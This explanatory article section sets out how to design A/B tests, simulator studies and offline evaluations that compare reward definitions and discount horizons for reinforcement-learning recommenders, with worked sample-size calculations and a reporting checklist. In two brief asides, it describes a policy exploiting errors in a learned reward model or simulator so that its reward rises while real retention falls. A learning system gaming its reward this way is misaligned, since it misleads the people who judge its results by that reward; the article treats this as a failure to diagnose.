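Each version in a comparison should get the same number of tuning trials and keep its own best settings, because settings that suit one version may not suit another. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026), which compares ways of planning app-based treatment, kept one set of training settings throughout its ablations. Some methods got worse as conditions changed, and the paper suggests that the settings no longer suited them.

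Each version also needs several training runs. Lee and colleagues averaged their results over ten random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. An A/B test of one trained copy per reward measures that copy precisely, but its confidence interval doesn't include the variation between training runs.

Keeping the data fixed is easier if engineers can calculate different rewards from the same logs. Pinterest used to rebuild a large table for every new reward definition. According to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Pinterest's engineers now store each user's actions in order and calculate the reward during training, which cut the time between an idea and an experiment from about three weeks to two days.

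The groups also have to match on anything else that could raise the outcome. *AdaGamma* (2026) reports a four-week test at JD Logistics of a method that varies γ with the user's state. The recommendations included coupons, so a policy could have won just by spending more on them. The team checked that coupon spending as a share of sales differed by less than 0.1% between the groups.

Finally, every version needs both a short-run and a long-run measure. In the ablations in *CALMRec* (2026), removing a penalty on poorly supported recommendations made the immediate ranking more accurate but lowered estimated long-run value. Someone judging by ranking accuracy alone would have thought this change was an improvement. Removing the system's short-term memory made the ranking 7.7% less accurate but did not significantly change long-run value.

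### A two-by-two example

Suppose a team crosses reward form with horizon and measures six-month retention. All the numbers are invented.

| | γ = 0 | γ = 0.95 | Effect of the longer horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned linear reward | 60.0% | 60.4% | +0.4 points |
| Learned reward | 60.3% | 59.9% | −0.4 points |
| Average | 60.15% | 60.15% | 0 |

A team that tested only the linear row would conclude that a short horizon was reducing retention. If it then lengthened the learned system's horizon too, retention there would fall by 0.4 points. If the team tested only the learned row instead, it would conclude that long horizons do harm and would never find the best of the four versions.

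Companies often compare only the old system (top left) with the new one (bottom right). Here that comparison shows a loss of 0.1 points, so the company might drop both ideas, although each helps on its own. The averages are also misleading, because they suggest that the horizon has no effect.

The interaction is the difference between the two horizon effects, −0.4 − 0.4 = −0.8 points. To explain it, the team would look at the learned reward in the bottom right cell. If it rose while retention fell, the policy was probably exploiting errors in the reward model, which can add up over a long horizon. If it fell as well, the training itself is a more likely cause.

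### Matching results to causes

| Result | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Different starting policies lead to different end states under the same reward | Local optimum | Train the worse version for longer |
| Raising γ closes the gap | Short horizon | Retune the version with γ = 0 |
| The reward rises and the north star falls, even at a high γ | Poor proxy | Change the training target and keep γ |
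| Exploration closes the gap | Failed search for lack of data | Stop exploring and see whether the gain lasts |
| Harm appears only when all users or creators get the new version | Poor equilibrium | Give each version its own training data |

If training stops too early, a difference in end states may reflect slow learning rather than a local optimum. In a test with 100 simulated users, *RecoMind* compared a network that started from an existing policy with one that started from random values. After 500,000 training steps, the randomly initialised network had still not reached the other's starting level.

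A clearer test is to take the best policy the team has found by any method and continue training it on the suspect reward. If the old system was stuck in a local optimum, the better policy also scores higher on that reward, so training should change it little. In the earlier example of viewers with a habit of watching clips or documentaries, a system that started with only documentaries would keep showing them. If the reward instead has too short a horizon or measures the wrong thing, training should pull the policy back towards the bad state.

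When the reward rises while the north-star metric falls, the cause could be either a poor proxy or a short horizon, since a myopic system that collects clicks today and loses visits next month produces the same pattern. To tell which, the team should first raise the discount factor γ without changing what the reward counts. If retention recovers, the horizon was the problem; otherwise, the team should change the target, for instance from clicks to predicted satisfaction.

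Even that order can mislead, because a learner may handle a long horizon badly. A failure to improve at γ = 0.95 is evidence against the horizon explanation only if the same learner can find delayed benefits where they are known to exist. Researchers can test this in a simulator.

### How many users the test needs

Suppose 60% of users are still active at the end of the test, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.1 percentage points at the 5% significance level. The number of users needed in each arm is:

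n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here p is the retention rate and d is the change to detect. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the 80% chance of detection. With p = 0.6 and d = 0.001, n is about 3.8 million.

An interaction is the difference between two differences, so its estimate contains the noise of four groups instead of two. The 2 in the formula becomes 4, and detecting an interaction of 0.1 points takes about 7.5 million users in each of the four cells, or 30 million in all. The invented interaction of 0.8 points would take about 120,000 per cell, because an effect eight times as large needs one sixty-fourth as many users.

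The two-by-two design can measure the average effects of both factors with no more users than a test of one factor would need, because every user's data contributes to both estimates. A total of 7.5 million users across the four cells is enough to detect an average effect of 0.1 points from either factor. Separate tests of the two factors would need 15 million users in total.

Large platforms can run tests of this size. The live test in *Save, Revisit, Retain* had about 12 million Pinterest users in each group for two months. With retention at 60%, a comparison of two groups that large could detect a change of about 0.06 percentage points, and a test with four such groups could detect an interaction of about 0.08 percentage points.

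Real effects can be smaller still. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that a new system, tested on 20% of users at Kuaishou, raised weekly retention by 0.021%, and describes a gain of that size as highly significant for the company. Detecting a change of 0.02 points at 60% retention would take about 94 million users per arm. Adjusting for users' activity before the test can reduce the number needed. If that activity explains 30% of the variation in retention, the test needs 30% fewer users.

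The team should choose in advance one or two interactions to test. Five factors form ten pairs, and ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive even if no pair interacts.

### What simulators can settle

Simulators are the cheapest place to run all 32 combinations, and they allow a team to restart the same users under different policies. Their best use is to test the test. Chagniot, Vasile and Rohde (2020), in *From Clicks to Conversions*, extend a shopping simulator so that a click on a recommended product changes what the user is likely to buy:

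new interests = (1 − κ) × old interests + κ × product's features

The researcher chooses κ, which controls how much recommendations change the user's interests. At κ = 0, they never change them, so a longer horizon should bring no benefit from doing so. At κ = 0.1, ten clicks on the same product close about 65% of the gap between the user's interests and the product. A sound test plan should find no such benefit at κ = 0 and be able to detect one at κ = 0.1. If it fails either check, the team has no reason to trust its results on real users.

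The same feature limits what a simulator can prove about a platform, since the result depends on the κ someone chose. Learning the simulator from logs removes that choice but adds other assumptions. *Generative Adversarial User Model for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendation System* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) estimates users' behaviour and their reward together from their click records. It assumes that users choose what satisfies them most, apart from some randomness, and that the recommender's reward equals the user's satisfaction. Those assumptions rule out a trap in which people systematically click on things they regret.

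A policy can also exploit a learned simulator's errors. *RL4RS* (2021), which provides research data from a real recommender, found that average rewards varied a lot with how the researchers split the data. It concludes that training and evaluating a policy in the same simulator is not yet a suitable method. Evaluating the policy in a second simulator, built from other users' data, is more reliable, although both simulators may share the same errors. Before using either simulator to study horizons, researchers can use Lee and colleagues' comparison of greedy choice with planning to check whether that simulator contains any delayed effects.

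### What logged data can settle

Logs are good for fitting a linear reward's weights, checking a reward model's predictions and discarding versions that are plainly bad. A common offline test measures how well a system predicts what users did next. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) points out that a system with a perfect score would recommend exactly what people would have found on their own.

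*Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) describes a more direct method, which its authors checked on Yahoo's front page. The site shows some users randomly chosen articles and logs their responses. To evaluate a new policy, researchers keep only the logged occasions on which the policy would have chosen the article the user saw. The average response on those occasions is an unbiased estimate of how the policy would do.

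With 20 articles to choose from, the method keeps one record in 20. Over a horizon of five choices, all five must match, so it keeps one sequence in 20⁵, or one in 3.2 million. Reweighting methods use the data more efficiently but have the same difficulty, because long sequences from a new policy are rare in an old policy's logs.

According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), evaluation from logs usually treats each recommendation as a separate decision. It can therefore answer questions about immediate reward but not about the discount factor γ. *RL4RS* adds that the logs often come from myopic systems, so a far-sighted policy has to rely on extrapolation to situations those systems seldom created. A long-horizon policy may look poor in this kind of evaluation only because the logs contain too little evidence in its favour.

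Only a live test measures whether real people come back. A practical plan is to run every combination in a simulator, use logged data to discard the weakest versions, and run four of the remaining versions in a live test long enough to measure the north-star metric.

### Versions that learn from each other's data

Even a large live test can pick the wrong version if both versions train on everybody's behaviour. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, found signs of this in a test on a large recommender that showed more newly published content to users in some countries. In the other countries, consumption of new content rose most where people's tastes overlapped with those in the treated countries. The recommender probably learned from treated users which new items were good, then showed those items to similar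 users elsewhere, but a correlation between countries does not prove this.

Shared data is especially misleading when the suspected cause is too little exploration. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) analyses a greedy learner, which can get stuck on an inferior item. When it runs alone, its expected losses grow in proportion to time. When it shares data with a version that explores, its total losses stay below a fixed limit, because only the other version's users receive the exploratory recommendations. The greedy version therefore wins the A/B test, but when the company launches it to everyone, it loses the exploration data that kept its losses low.

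Li and colleagues prove that, in their model, the test still picks the better version when the other is worse because it explores too much. They also propose a warning sign for cases where the worse version explores too little, based on the gradual increase in traffic that companies often use for a launch. In a hypothetical example, version A explores and version B does not.

| Share of users on B | Likes per 100 recommendations, A | Likes per 100 recommendations, B | Likes per 100 recommendations, all users |
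|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.0 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| 50% | 47.5 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| 90% | 44.0 | 46.0 | 45.8 |

B leads by two likes at every stage, yet the overall average falls as B takes over. B might get only 42 likes once it has all the traffic. The fall could also be seasonal, since the stages happen at different times, so the team should keep a small comparison group on a fixed policy throughout.

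Brennan and colleagues compare three ways to prevent the problem:

| Design | What the team separates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data-diverted | Each version trains only on its own users' data | Both versions have less data, which may hurt one more than the other |
| Cluster-randomised | Whole groups of similar users, such as countries, get the same version | Less precise results, and some influence still crosses between groups |
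| User-corpus co-diverted | Each version has its own users and its own items | Less data and a smaller catalogue |

In the simulations, the ordinary test sometimes overestimated how often users took up recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. All three designs reduced the error. In the main comparison, separating both users and items usually helped most and clustering least, but clustering did not introduce a new error from shrinking the data or the catalogue.

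If the data-diverted arms differ in size, the larger one learns from more data. Researchers can avoid this by running two small arms of equal size and leaving everyone else out of the comparison. Sigerson and colleagues warn that separating the data can also make a version behave differently in the test than after launch.

Clustering can greatly increase the number of users an experiment needs. If each cluster has a million people and a shared local cause accounts for just 0.01% of the variation in retention, the number needed per arm rises by a factor of about 1 + 999,999 × 0.0001 ≈ 101, from 3.8 million to about 380 million.

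### Harm that depends on creators

An ordinary test on a few users barely changes creators' incentives, but dividing items as well as users between the test arms can address this problem. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this on a short-video platform. They assigned matching shares of users and videos to each arm, for example 5% of each, so that a video in the test got about as much exploration as it would after a full launch. They also suggest keeping all of a creator's videos in one arm.

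The treatment arm reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos. The number of videos that then earned more than 100 positive interactions within seven days, without further help, rose by 119%. Over three months, the numbers passing much higher thresholds, from 10,000 to 10 million, rose by about half. The gap between the arms kept widening, which Su and colleagues attribute to creators in the treatment arm making more videos that found an audience.

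To connect this to users, the team ran a separate four-week test that hid a random part of the catalogue from some people. Fewer of them had a satisfying visit on a given day, and the loss grew over time. The two experiments suggest that exploration helps users by enlarging the supply of good videos. The evidence is indirect, because hiding established videos at random may not have the opposite effect of discovering new ones.

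Exploration can reduce short-run engagement only slightly. *Online Matching* (2023) reports a 0.05% loss in a test with a similar design. An ordinary A/B test would have measured that loss but missed most of the growth in the catalogue.

The same design can test for a poor equilibrium. If a reward does harm only when creators are separated as well as users and training data, the creators' response is the likely cause. Harm that grows as the treated share rises from 5% to 25% and then 50% would support this. The team has to give creators months to adapt and check that the smaller catalogue does not explain the result.

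### Averages that hide a loss

A test should measure the whole app as well as the page that changed, because at both YouTube and Pinterest a gain on one page came with losses elsewhere.

The team should also split results by user group, as Pinterest found when its less active users did worse. If 80% of users gain 0.1 points of retention and 20% lose 0.3, the average still rises by 0.02. The groups should be defined by users' behaviour before the test. If a reward turns occasional users into regulars, grouping users by their activity during the test would count those users as regulars and miss the gain among occasional users. Measuring the effect on a group that makes up 20% of users as precisely as the average effect on all users also requires a test five times as large.

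Sigerson and colleagues note that short tests over-represent very active users and can exclude anyone who does not open the app while the test runs. Assigning all registered accounts to test groups in advance, including dormant ones, would at least show who is missing.

### When the treatment changes during the test

A six-month test rarely compares the same two systems from start to finish. Sigerson and colleagues report that many long-term experiments keep adding new features to one arm, so the result reflects the whole sequence of changes. Even if engineers change nothing, a recommender that retrains on new data will behave differently at the end of the test than it did at the start.

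To isolate the reward's effect, the team should keep everything else fixed or apply the same updates to both arms on the same day. Both arms can continue retraining if they follow the same timetable. If the team cannot avoid changing one arm, it can start a new holdout before each major change. Comparing users in successive holdouts over the same dates then estimates what the change made between them added, provided the team assigned both groups at random. Sigerson and colleagues consider it an open problem to isolate the effects of single refinements and their interactions.

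### Reporting checklist

- The north-star metric, the length of the test and the smallest effect worth detecting, all chosen beforehand.
- The full reward schedule for every version, including weights, crediting rules, γ and the length of a step.
- Results for the tuned linear reward and for the myopic version of the same model.
- The number of tuning trials and training runs for each version, and the starting policy.
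- The training reward and the north-star metric side by side, over time.
- Every cell of the design with its confidence interval, including cells that showed no effect.
- Which data each version trained on, and whether creators and items were separate.
- Effects for the whole platform and for user groups defined before the test.
- The date of every change to either arm.
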